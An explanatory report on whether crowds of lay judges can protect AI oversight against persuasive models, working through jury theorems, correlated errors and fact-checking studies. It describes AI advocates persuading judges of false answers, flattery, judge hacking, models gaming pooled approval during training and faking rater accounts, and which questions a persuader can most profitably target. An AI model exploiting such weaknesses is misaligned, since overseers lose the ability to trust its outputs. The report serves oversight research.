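# Crowds of Non-Experts as a Defence Against Persuasive AI

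## The proposal and the argument for it

Combining many people's answers is an old way of dealing with unreliable judgment. AI oversight researchers have taken it up because AI systems now write fluent arguments that most of their readers can't check. They hope that a hundred non-experts together are harder to mislead than any one of them.

Suppose a language model gets a physics question with two possible answers and writes a convincing case for the false one. A reader who knows little physics accepts it. Now suppose 100 such readers see the same text and vote. If 40 accept the false answer and 60 choose the right one, the majority is right despite the 40 mistakes. If 60 accept the false answer, the majority is wrong, and asking 10,000 similar readers would make the wrong result more certain.

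Experimenters can easily produce something close to the bad outcome. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), psychology undergraduates answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each student then chatted about five of the questions with GPT-4.5, a since-retired OpenAI model, which was instructed to argue for an assigned answer. On the last question, the model always argued against the student's first answer. Among students whose first answer to that question was right, 96% switched to the false answer when the model had argued for the truth on all four earlier questions, and 71% switched when it had done so on only two.

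Those groups were small (24 and 21 students), and each student's last question was one they felt unsure of. A crowd facing a single question would include some people who felt sure, and they are harder to persuade. Still, if judges on one question behaved anything like these students, a majority vote would give the false answer.

In this report, a *lay judge* is a person without expertise in a question who gives a verdict or rating on it. A *rater* is a lay judge who scores posts, notes or model answers for a platform or a data-labelling company. The *aggregation rule* is the procedure that turns many judgments into one verdict. For a choice between two answers, it is usually a majority vote. For numbers, it is usually the mean (the sum divided by the count) or the median (the middle value when the judgments are in order). If five people estimate a quantity at 2, 2, 3, 6 and 7, the mean is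 4 and the median is 3. If the 7 were 70, the mean would rise to 16.6 and the median would still be 3. A *shared shift* is a push in one direction on all or most judges, and averaging doesn't remove it. If a persuasive speaker gets all five people to add 2 to their original estimates, the mean and the median both rise by 2.

### Where people use pooled lay judgment, or want to

Professional fact-checkers cannot keep pace with what people post, and much of the public distrusts them. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, cite a survey in which half of Americans, and 70% of Republicans, thought fact-checkers were biased. They proposed averaging the ratings of politically balanced groups of laypeople. To test this, they hired 1,128 Americans to rate the headlines and opening lines of news articles from a set of 207 that Facebook's algorithms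 had flagged. They then compared the averages with the ratings of three professionals who had researched every article. Community Notes, the system on the social network X in which users write and rate notes on misleading posts, uses a related method that looks for agreement between people who usually disagree.

Developers also rely on lay judges to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare or score a model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues find human judgment at every stage of alignment training, from the choice of data to the auditing of AI systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks in its research agenda *Cognitive Science* whether pooling many raters' responses, with extra weight on the confident ones, would give a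 better training signal than individual responses. The question applies when a model has more knowledge of its task than its raters do, for example when it writes code and the raters can't tell from reading the code whether it will run.

The agenda also covers *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge. The assumption is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Experiments used one judge per debate until, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested panels that voted or discussed the case. They did this partly because of *judge hacking*, in which a strong model learns and exploits its judge's biases. They compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one assigned answer, true or false, to a judge. They treat consultancy as a stand-in for RLHF.

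### Galton's ox and Condorcet's jury

The standard example of a wise crowd comes from a cattle show in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the entry cards and discarded 13 as defective or illegible. *Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907) reported that the median of the other 787 estimates was 1,207 pounds, 0.8% above the true weight of 1,198. Galton favoured the median on democratic grounds, since a majority of the competitors would have called any other figure too high or too low.

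Both of Galton's numbers were slightly wrong. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, rechecked the worksheets and found that the median guess was 1,208 and the true weight was 1,197. The mean guess, which Galton published only after a correspondent raised the matter, matched the true weight exactly.

The contest's conditions favoured an accurate result, though. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, objected that most entrants in such contests were probably butchers, farmers or others who estimated the weight of cattle as part of their job, which makes them poor stand-ins for lay judges. The entrance fee discouraged jokers, and the prize gave people a reason to try. Galton also noted that the judgments were "uninfluenced by oratory and the like", a condition that an AI advocate removes.

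The theory dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered a majority vote between two options, one of them correct. He showed that if every voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of one another, then a larger group is more likely to choose correctly. As the group grows, its chance of being right approaches certainty. If each voter's chance is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right, and MathWorld notes that the best group then has one member.

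### The argument in four premises

For text that an AI system has written, the case for pooling comes to this:

1. After seeing the AI's output, more than half of the judges are still right on the question asked.
2. Their errors are largely not shared.
3. The votes come from real people who did the judging.
4. The party under judgment cannot steer the aggregation rule.

Therefore the pooled verdict is reliable.

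The words "on the question asked" matter because a vote depends on *item-level accuracy*, the share of judges who are right on one particular question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) separates general competence, a person's chance of being right across all the cases they might face, from specific competence, their chance of being right given the facts of one case. Jurors can judge well in general and still do worse than chance in trials where a lying witness seems honest.

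Accuracy varies widely between questions. Jones and colleagues picked questions that people do badly on and tested them on 90 students, with no AI involved. Average accuracy was 47%, but accuracy on individual questions ranged from 19% to 88%. A large vote on the hardest question would fail even before a model made an argument. Half of the questions fell between 38% and 58%, and a nine-point drop would leave a majority wrong on every one of those. A persuasive model threatens the first premise because it can tailor its argument to the question being voted on, and the judges' good record on other questions doesn't protect them there.

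A secret ballot doesn't rule out shared errors, because voters who never meet can still rely on the same misleading evidence. A persuasive model threatens the second premise because every judge reads its text, which makes that text a common cause of their votes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives a related reason to doubt that debate and similar methods will work: they have no good way to aggregate correlated evidence.

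One can try to recover independence by holding the common cause fixed. Among judges who have all read the same text, the remaining errors may be fairly independent, because one judge skims and another half-remembers a physics lesson. But the judges must then also be competent after reading that text, and if it is misleading they may not be. *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* (2012) generalises the difficulty: none of the notions of probability it considers justifies both of Condorcet's assumptions at once. The first premise begins "after seeing the AI's output" because it is not enough to know that 70% of people had the right answer beforehand.

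The third premise, that real people did the judging, depends on how the organiser recruits raters. If any user can flag a post, hostile groups can flood the system, including with bots. Allen and colleagues argued in 2021 that inviting users at random, or hiring raters, largely removes this danger because attackers would need many invitations. That was before hired raters could paste the task into ChatGPT. A capable model threatens the premise because it can run false accounts and do the work of raters who are supposed to judge for themselves.

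A persuasive model threatens the fourth premise because it can learn to steer the rule over many rounds of training, rather than just fool a judge once. Training on pooled approval rewards whatever the rule scores highly, so the model's output drifts towards that, whether or not it is true. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes the risk as rewarding behaviour that "looks good" without being good. User preferences add to this risk. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), users prefer fluent, agreeable outputs that make them feel confident, even when those outputs reduce their scepticism.

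Giving extra weight to confident judges, one of the ideas on AISI's list, could give a persuasive AI another way to influence the crowd's answer. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, students' average confidence on the last question rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% after it, while accuracy fell from 51% to 47%. Weighting by confidence would have given these students far more influence after the conversation, although they were no more accurate. Such a rule may work better with debate, because judges hear both sides. Carro and colleagues found that judges who were confident after a debate were right more often than the rest.

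### Error, bias, persuasion and manipulation

In a large group, random errors, such as misreading the question or guessing, fall in both directions and mostly cancel out. Partisan bias is harder to remove, because supporters of the same party tend to make the same errors about a story that suits them. But supporters of opposing parties err in opposite directions, so a politically balanced crowd can offset at least part of this bias.

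Good evidence, honestly presented, also produces a shared shift, which the organiser wants to keep. Lay judges start out knowing little about the question, so if no argument could move them, the panel would only report what they had believed beforehand. In Carro and colleagues' debates, human judges were right less than half the time before they read the arguments and more than half the time afterwards.

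Manipulation sways judges by means that would work as well for a false claim as for a true one, such as inventing a statistic or flattering the listener. Flattery was the strategy most associated with success in Jones and colleagues' conversations. Judges can therefore reach a true verdict through manipulation, as when a model flatters them into the right answer, or a false one through honest persuasion, as when an adviser has bad evidence.

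A count of votes won't show which of these happened, because if 80 judges out of 100 move to the same answer, the total is the same whether a proof or a compliment moved them. Pooling can still work under strong persuasion only if arguments for true answers win more often than arguments for false ones, which is called a truth advantage. Jones and colleagues found no overall truth advantage in their first experiment. On the last question, the model persuaded students 76% of the time when it argued for the true answer and 82% of the time when it argued for the false one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Across all four of their experiments, they found an advantage only in conversation and only among people who were already very confident of their answer.

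The students were also poor judges of what had happened to them. Those whose adviser had argued for the wrong answer on all four earlier questions noticed that it was often wrong. But when asked why, they rated honest error almost as highly as instructions to mislead (5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale).

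## How averaging removes error, and which errors it leaves

### Condorcet's theorem in numbers

Suppose a panel of n judges meets Condorcet's conditions, and each judge is right with probability p. Let n be odd so that the panel cannot tie. The votes then behave like n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p, with heads standing for a correct vote. The panel is right if more than half of the tosses land heads.

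If three judges are each independently right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648. The calculation for larger panels is the same but has more terms.

| Judges | Chance of a correct majority if each judge is right 60% of the time | Chance if each judge is right 45% of the time |
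| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 3 | 65% | 43% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Suppose 101 people judge independently, each with a 60% chance of being right, and a persuasive message lowers that chance to 45%. The accuracy of their majority vote falls by 82 percentage points. Adding judges makes a majority vote more accurate when each is right more than half the time, and less accurate when each is right less than half the time, so the message lowers a large panel's accuracy more than a small one's.

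In a large crowd, a small difference in individual accuracy can determine whether the majority is right. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) calculate that a majority of 100,000 independent voters, each right 51% of the time, would be wrong in about one vote in eight billion. They take this as evidence against the assumptions of Condorcet's jury theorem, since no real electorate is that reliable. By symmetry, if each voter were right 49% of the time, the majority would almost never be right.

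A simple model shows how much persuasion it takes to push voters' accuracy below one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by Boland, Proschan and Tong in which each voter copies an opinion leader with a fixed probability, c, and otherwise judges alone, with probability p of being right. If the leader is wrong, a voter is right only if they don't copy and then judge correctly, which has probability p(1 − c). That stays above one half only if c is below 1 − 1/(2p). The limit is one in six for voters who are right 60% of the time when judging alone, and three in eight for those who are right 80% of the time. The fall from 60% to 45% in the table corresponds to a copying rate of one in four. An AI that argues for an assigned false answer can take the leader's place, and unlike a fallible leader, it is wrong every time.

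Owen, Grofman and Feld proved that majority voting can work even when judges differ in ability. If the judges are independent, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the group grows when their average accuracy is above one half, and approaches zero when it is below. Small panels can be exceptions. In one of their examples, three of five judges are right 80% of the time and two are always wrong. Their average accuracy is 48%, yet the panel is right 51.2% of the time, which is the chance that all three better judges are right at once. A large crowd with the same mix would almost always be wrong. A persuader who completely fools 40% of a large crowd can therefore make its majority vote wrong, even if the other members are unaffected and right 80% of the time.

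### What an average cancels and what it keeps

The same ideas apply in a different form when judges give numbers instead of votes. Jack Soll, a professor at Duke University, asks his students how many dollars' worth of nickels fit in a 1.5-litre water bottle. According to Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, guesses range from $20 to $2,000, but the class average is $70 and the true value is $69. Such examples may overstate the benefit of averaging. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) cites recent analyses of professional forecasts in which the crowd often had only a modest advantage over a randomly chosen forecaster, and suggests that people remember the striking successes.

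To see what an average can do in general, write each judge's estimate as the truth, plus a shift b that is the same for every judge, plus noise that varies from judge to judge. The noise has mean zero and variance σ² (so σ is its typical size), and the noise of any two judges has correlation ρ. When n judges average their estimates, the expected squared error is

b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The variance of the sum of n estimates consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Averaging divides this total by n², which gives ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n. Only the second term contains n, so adding judges reduces only that term.

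Here is the typical error (the square root of the formula) when σ is 20:

| Judges | No correlation, no shift | ρ = 0.1, no shift | ρ = 0.1, shift of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 22.4 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 13.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 6.6 | 12.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 6.3 | 11.8 |

If judges make independent errors, a panel a hundred times larger cuts the error of the average to a tenth. But going from 100 judges to 10,000 barely helps if their errors have a correlation of even 0.1.

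The *effective number of judges* expresses this loss as the number of independent judges whose average would be as precise as that of the n correlated ones. It equals n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), so at ρ = 0.1, 100 judges are as precise as about nine independent ones. The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ however large n becomes, and this limit is 10 at ρ = 0.1 and about 3 at ρ = 0.3. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out bounds of this kind and found that the value of each further dependent source can fall very quickly towards a limit.

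The effective number leaves out the shift b. Correlated noise limits how much adding judges can help, but adding them still helps a little, and over many questions the noise pushes the panel up about as often as down. The shift b remains in full at every panel size and on every question it affects. Nobody could tell the two apart from the votes on a single question, because the judges err together in both cases. Persuasion turns correlated noise into a shift. A confusing question may mislead the judges in either direction when there is no advocate, but an advocate picks the direction, so errors that would have varied by chance across questions become systematic.

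### Ladha: how much correlation a vote can survive

Real voters read the same newspapers and talk to each other, so theorists asked how much votes could depend on one another before Condorcet's conclusion failed. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, credits Krishna Ladha with showing in 1992 that the majority in a large crowd is still almost certain to be right if the average covariance between voters is small enough. (Covariance is correlation scaled by the size of the errors.) Pivato proves a more general result that also covers votes among several options and averages of numbers. It still requires that the judges lean towards the truth and that their average covariance shrink towards zero as the crowd grows.

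Weak correlation among all judges can reduce their effective number more than strong correlation within small groups, because the effective number depends on the correlation averaged over all pairs. Suppose 1,000 judges belong to 100 circles of ten friends, with a correlation of 0.5 within each circle and none between circles. Few of the possible pairs are friends, so the average correlation is only 0.0045 and the effective number of judges is about 180. Doubling the number of circles doubles the effective number. If the 1,000 judges are instead strangers who have all read the same text, and this gives every pair a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is about 10, and recruiting more readers of that text won't raise it above 10.

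A widely read AI argument makes judges' opinions depend on a common influence, so it breaks Ladha's and Pivato's condition. Private conversations with an AI don't necessarily avoid the problem, because a model that argues for the same answer in each one still influences every pair of judges in the same direction.

Opinions can also spread from judge to judge. Pivato reports that Berg and Ladha modelled this with urns. In a Pólya urn, each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour, so an early run of wrong votes makes later wrong votes more likely. A majority in that model beats a single voter, but its chance of being right doesn't approach certainty. The majority's chance does approach certainty in another urn model, which has a different kind of dependence between draws.

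### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose judges have 80% item-level accuracy on half of a set of questions and 40% on the other half. Their average is 60%, the same accuracy at which a panel of 101 judges had a 98% success rate in the first table. Here, adding judges helps only at first. A panel of five gets 63% of the questions right, but a panel of 101 gets 51%, because it gets nearly all of the easier questions right and nearly all of the harder ones wrong.

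The effective number of judges doesn't reveal this problem. Over the whole set of questions, the correlation between two judges' being right is one sixth (the variance of item-level accuracy, 0.04, divided by the variance of a single judge's success, 0.24), so the effective number is at most six. A majority vote of five independent judges, each right 60% of the time, would be right 68% of the time, but the large correlated panel does worse than one person. The formula reflects how much the share of correct votes varies between questions, but the majority is right only on questions where that share is above one half.

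In an example from Dietrich and Spiekermann, voters are right 99% of the time on easy questions and 49% of the time on difficult ones. With equal numbers of each, an individual is right 74% of the time overall. The majority vote of a large group is right only half the time, because individual accuracy just below 50% is enough to make the majority wrong on every difficult question.

They built a new jury theorem around this problem, with two assumptions:

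- Votes are independent once one fixes the *problem*, by which they mean the correct answer together with every common influence on the voters: shared evidence, shared theories, even the weather.
- Every voter has the same accuracy on a given problem, and that accuracy is more often high than low. An accuracy of 60% must be at least as common as 40%, 80% at least as common as 20%, and so on for every such pair.

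Under these assumptions, larger groups do at least as well as smaller ones, but their success rate levels off. The limit is the share of problems on which voters are right more than half the time, plus half the share on which they are right exactly half the time. If economic advisers face easy problems 80% of the time and difficult ones 20% of the time, even a very large panel is right only 80% of the time. The authors' example of a difficult problem is the 2008 banking crisis, when most economists had the same misleading data and relied on similar faulty assumptions.

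One of their illustrative distributions shows what persuasion could do:

| Item-level accuracy | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of problems | 10% | 20% | 35% | 20% | 10% | 5% |

An individual here is right 57% of the time, and the majority vote of a very large crowd is right 65% of the time. Suppose an AI lowers individual accuracy from 60% to 40% on the problems where it was 60%, and leaves the other problems unchanged. Overall individual accuracy falls from 57% to 50%. The majority's accuracy falls from 65% to 30%, because the majority is now wrong on every problem in the largest group. An advocate that can choose which questions to argue does best to choose ones like these, where a modest drop in individual accuracy changes the majority's answer.

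Here, persuasion breaks the assumption about accuracy. Independence can survive, provided that judges don't copy one another's votes. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that someone persuaded by another voter's argument isn't voting a certain way just because the other person is. Dietrich and Spiekermann agree, and count a persuasive speech among the common influences that make up the problem. They use this to defend deliberation, which can turn difficult problems into easier ones by spreading good evidence and arguments. The mathematics doesn't guarantee this improvement, and a misleading argument turns easy problems into difficult ones.

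### Judges who all have the same evidence

In a courtroom, a new juror brings only another reading of the evidence that the others have already seen. Condorcet's conclusion would make sense if each new juror brought fresh evidence, as a new witness might. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows that sharing evidence keeps the jurors' votes from being independent in Condorcet's sense. Suppose an observer knows that the defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors voted to acquit. The observer will suspect that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit too. If the votes were independent, learning the first ten would not change what the observer expects of the eleventh.

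Their model assumes that the truth affects votes only through the evidence, and that jurors interpret the evidence independently of one another. It also assumes that, whatever the evidence is, each juror is more likely than not to interpret it as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, the probability that the majority reaches the ideal interpretation approaches certainty, but the probability that the majority is correct rises only to the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. If the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, an ideal observer may convict that person, and so may a jury of any size.

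This changes how much confidence a lopsided vote deserves. If 100 jurors are each right 60% of the time, the defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and the vote is 60–40 for guilt, the probability of guilt in Condorcet's model is 99.97%. In Dietrich and List's model, it is about 90% if the jurors interpret evidence ideally 60% of the time and the evidence is misleading one time in ten. A unanimous vote wouldn't raise it further. A court that requires 95% certainty could therefore never convict on the jury's vote, and Dietrich and List note that the same can be true for a unanimous jury of ten million.

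An AI advocate can mislead the panel in this model in two ways. It might supply false evidence, such as an invented study that even an ideal reader would accept if they couldn't look it up. The model's assumptions about the judges would still hold, but the panel would fail because misleading evidence had become more common. Alternatively, the AI might leave the facts alone and add a fallacious argument that an ideal reader would see through but most lay judges would not. That breaks the competence assumption, so a larger panel is more likely to misread evidence that pointed to the truth. Adding more judges of the same kind would help with neither problem. Better-trained judges could help against the fallacious argument, but the panel would need some way to check the invented study.

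### Shared information counted too heavily

Even judges who reason perfectly can produce a bad average. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, consider judges who each have some information in common and some of their own. Let s be the estimate that the shared information suggests and m its weight, meaning how much evidence lies behind it. Judge i also has a private signal tᵢ, with weight ℓ. Someone who could see everything would estimate

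(ms + ℓΣtᵢ)/(m + nℓ)

where Σtᵢ is the sum of all n private signals. The shared evidence counts once and each private signal is added to it. But each judge can see only one private signal, so the best individual estimate is (ms + ℓtᵢ)/(m + ℓ). Averaging these gives the shared evidence a weight of m/(m + ℓ), however many judges there are.

Coin flips show how much error can remain when people share evidence. Suppose a hundred people want to know how often a coin lands heads, and none of them knows that it is fair. They all watch the same 20 flips, of which 14 land heads, and then each makes ten more in private. Leaving aside prior beliefs about coins, each person should base their estimate on the 30 flips they know about. These estimates will average about 63%, whereas someone who pooled all 1,020 flips would estimate about 50.4%. With 10,000 people the average would still be 63%, even though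 nobody had made a mistake, because everyone has counted the same lucky run of heads. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, makes the same point about crowds that are both large and skilled.

Shared information also includes beliefs that judges already hold. In Palley and Soll's experiment with 72 coins, participants' answers leaned towards 50%. Palley and Soll think this may reflect a belief that coins are usually fair.

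Researchers disagree about whether double counting fully explains the weakness of averages. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* argues that it doesn't, because averaging also gives too little weight to private information. The coin example has both faults, where the private flips make up 98% of the evidence but get a third of the weight.

This theory assumes that the shared signal is honest and that judges give it the weight it deserves. Persuasion can break both assumptions. If an AI's text contains no real evidence, it deserves no weight, and any weight judges give it moves the average. A fluent text can also lead judges to discount what they already know, and then the average leaves out the private information that made the crowd worth asking.

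There is field evidence that limiting shared information can help. *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds* (2020) reports experiments on Estimize, a website where users forecast company earnings. The consensus was more accurate when the researchers restricted the information that users could see before forecasting. Estimize switched to blind forecasting in November 2015. No advocate had produced the restricted information, so the benefit didn't depend on anyone trying to mislead the forecasters.

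### Diversity as an accounting identity

The social scientist Scott Page put the value of disagreement into an equation known as the diversity prediction theorem:

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − diversity

The crowd's estimate is the mean, and diversity is the average squared distance of the individual estimates from that mean. If the truth is 4, then for the five estimates from the previous section (2, 2, 3, 6 and 7), the average individual squared error and the diversity are both 4.4, and the crowd's error is zero.

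The equation holds for any set of numbers, whether or not the judges are independent or competent, so persuasion cannot make it false. For the same reason, it offers no protection against persuasion. If a speaker gets all five people to add 2 to their estimates, diversity stays at 4.4 while the crowd's squared error rises from 0 to 4. Douven therefore defines useful diversity as weak correlation between errors rather than as the spread of estimates.

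Persuasion can make individuals more accurate on average while making the crowd less accurate. Suppose an AI argues that the answer is 6, and each of the five people moves their estimate halfway towards it. They now say 4, 4, 4.5, 6 and 6.5. Their average squared error has fallen from 4.4 to 2.1, largely because the people who guessed low have moved closer to the truth. But diversity has fallen further, from 4.4 to 1.1, so the crowd's squared error has risen from 0 to 1. An experimenter who scored only individual estimates would conclude that the AI's false argument had improved accuracy.

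## How lay crowds compare with professional fact-checkers

News stories are a fairly easy test of the first premise, that most judges are right on the question asked. Some stories are false, and some of their authors meant to deceive, but nobody wrote them to get past a panel of raters. If lay crowds judge them badly, they are unlikely to do well against an AI that is arguing with them.

### The favourable result

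Allen and colleagues started with 796 articles that Facebook supplied, dropped those with dead links or no factual claim in the headline or opening sentence, and randomly chose their 207 from the rest. They recruited raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each rater scored 20 of these headlines and opening sentences from one to seven on qualities such as accuracy, reliability and lack of bias. Half of the raters also saw the publisher's web domain. Raters spent an average of 36 seconds on each rating, which left no time for research. The three fact-checkers, all experienced freelancers, read each article in full and could spend half an hour investigating it.

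The researchers measured agreement by correlation, r, which is 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The three fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average. When they labelled each article "true", "misleading", "false" or "not sure", all three chose the same label for only 49% of articles, and each chose a different label for 9%.

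Allen and colleagues then simulated crowds with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and compared each crowd's average rating with the fact-checkers' average. When raters knew the publisher, a crowd of eight reached a correlation of 0.58, statistically indistinguishable from the fact-checkers' 0.62, and a crowd of 22 reached 0.66. Without the publisher's name, a crowd needed 12 raters to come about as close. Keeping only raters with above-average political knowledge didn't significantly improve a crowd of 26 but roughly halved the number of raters needed to match the fact-checkers.

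Given one article that most of the fact-checkers had called true and one that they hadn't, a crowd of 26 laypeople who knew each article's publisher rated the first higher 86% of the time. The figure was at least 90% for the half of the articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous, and under 80% for the other half.

Both measures depend only on how the articles compare with one another. If every rater scored every article a point too high, the correlation and the 86% would stay the same, but many false articles might be judged true. To turn the scores into verdicts, the researchers needed a cut-off, which they fitted to the fact-checkers' labels for some of the articles and tested on the rest. The crowd was then right about 83% of the time on articles where the fact-checkers were unanimous and 74% where they disagreed. It might do worse if the cut-off were set without expert labels.

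### The unfavourable one

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Moderating with the Mob* (2021). They took each day's most popular article from three groups of low-quality news sites: left-leaning, right-leaning and without a clear slant (*A Modest Ox*, Tech Policy Press). About 90 Americans and a group of professional fact-checkers judged each article within 72 hours of publication. The researchers treated the fact-checkers' most common answer as the truth.

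Across 135 articles, the crowd's most common answer matched the fact-checkers' less than 63% of the time. A single fact-checker matched the most common answer of the others 72.8% of the time. Crowds of people with high political knowledge reached 64%. The best machine-learning methods for combining ratings reached 68%, close to the 69.4% that a single fact-checker scored on the articles used in that comparison.

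By the fact-checkers' standard, crowds gave the wrong verdict on more than a third of the articles. Less than half of the public would probably have judged most of those articles correctly, so a larger crowd wouldn't have helped with them.

Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, looked for the source of the disagreement by having new raters and four journalists judge nearly all of Allen and colleagues' articles and many of Godel's. They found that the two teams had used different benchmarks. Allen and colleagues compared the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers, but compared each fact-checker with another individual. An average is easier to predict because individual quirks partly cancel out. If the fact-checkers' ratings correlate with one another at 0.62 and vary by about the same amount,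 a correlation of 0.66 with their average corresponds to only about 0.57 with one of them. When both were compared with an individual fact-checker, a large crowd that had seen only headlines did slightly worse than one fact-checker, as Resnick and colleagues confirmed from data in the earlier study's appendix.

Chance may explain some of the rest. Resnick and colleagues calculated that if a method is right 65% of the time, its score on 135 articles will vary by chance by about eight percentage points in either direction. A ten-point gap between a crowd and a fact-checker therefore isn't strong evidence of a difference in accuracy.

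Godel's team suspected that their articles were harder to judge than the ones Facebook selected for Allen and colleagues. Facebook's selection included mainstream outlets, and in unpublished work Godel's team had found that people judge mainstream stories better than stories from low-quality sites. Allen and colleagues couldn't audit the selection, and they acknowledged that Facebook might have given them easy articles to make crowdsourcing look good. But their crowds did even better on headlines that researchers had chosen for an earlier study. When Resnick and colleagues reran 98 of the low-quality articles from Godel's study, panels of 19 or more laypeople predicted a journalist's rating better than three other journalists did. The journalists were easier to outperform on those articles because they agreed with one another less.

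Timing is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the different results. Many of the articles in Allen and colleagues' study were months or years old, so raters might already have seen a correction. Raters in Godel's study saw each story before other outlets had much chance to respond to it. However, Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2021) found in *Can the crowd judge truthfulness?* that crowd workers judged even recent statements about COVID-19 accurately, although those workers also had to provide evidence. When an AI has just composed an argument for a panel, nobody has had time to publish a rebuttal.

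### Who decides what is true

In these studies, a crowd is "right" when it agrees with experts, but experts often disagree with each other. Allen and colleagues cite earlier comparisons between fact-checking organisations in which agreement was 0.66 in one case and as low as 0.47 in another. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI-written news reporting, experts who checked individual claims had an agreement score of only 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They differed mostly over how strict to be, such as how much evidence a claim about "most states" needs. A fact-checker then reviewed more than 200 claims that the experts had marked true and an AI judge had flagged as false. In 60% of these cases, the AI was right or the claim was open to a genuine objection.

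A crowd scored against experts' judgments can be marked down for being right when the experts are wrong, and credited for sharing their bias. Resnick and colleagues found that liberal raters agreed with journalists more than conservative raters did, but couldn't tell whether this was because the liberals were better informed or because the journalists shared their slant.

This dispute matters less for questions with a definite answer, such as whether a piece of code will run. But lay crowds may be worse at technical questions. *Two Fault Lines* (2026), a paper on Community Notes, cites a 2020 study by Bhuiyan and colleagues in which crowd ratings of credibility were closer to those of journalism experts than to those of science experts. Good results on news may therefore overstate how well the same people would judge an AI's claims about physics.

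### Letting raters look things up

Resnick and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether raters do better with outside evidence. For each article, they collected ratings from 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives under each of three conditions. Some raters only read the article. Others also searched the web and submitted the best evidence they found. A third group read the article and reviewed up to four of the links that the searchers had submitted, including the favourites of each political camp. The researchers then calculated how many lay raters it took to predict a journalist's rating as well as one, two or three other journalists could (rounded up here):

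| What raters did | To match one journalist | To match two | To match three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the article | 8 | more than 54 | more than 54 |
| Read it and searched | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Read it and reviewed others' links | 4 | 14 | more than 54 |

Individual raters did about equally well whether they searched for evidence or reviewed a shared set of links. In panels of five or more, those who searched did better. Resnick and colleagues suggest this is because people who had all seen the same links made the same mistakes. The theory predicts this disadvantage when raters share evidence.

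Even for the searchers, larger panels soon stopped helping. The averages of two random panels of 18 correlated at 0.94, so adding raters could remove little more individual noise. In the study, which Facebook funded, more people dropped out or failed the screening in the search condition, so some of the searchers' advantage may have come from who they were.

Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, report nearly the opposite. Their team, which overlaps with Godel's, ran five experiments in which they encouraged or required people to search online before judging a story. In the first and last, they compared searchers with a separate group. In the other three, people judged a story, searched, and judged it again. Searching changed the share of people who rated a story true by this many percentage points:

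| Experiment | False or misleading stories | True stories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. New stories, separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. New stories, before and after | +7.1 | +2.1 (could be chance) |
| 3. The same stories three to six months later, before and after | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. COVID-19 stories, before and after | +6.7 | +3.0 (could be chance) |
| 5. New stories, separate groups, searches recorded | +10.7 | +15 |

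In the second experiment, 17.6% of the people who had correctly rejected a false story accepted it after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly accepted one went on to reject it.

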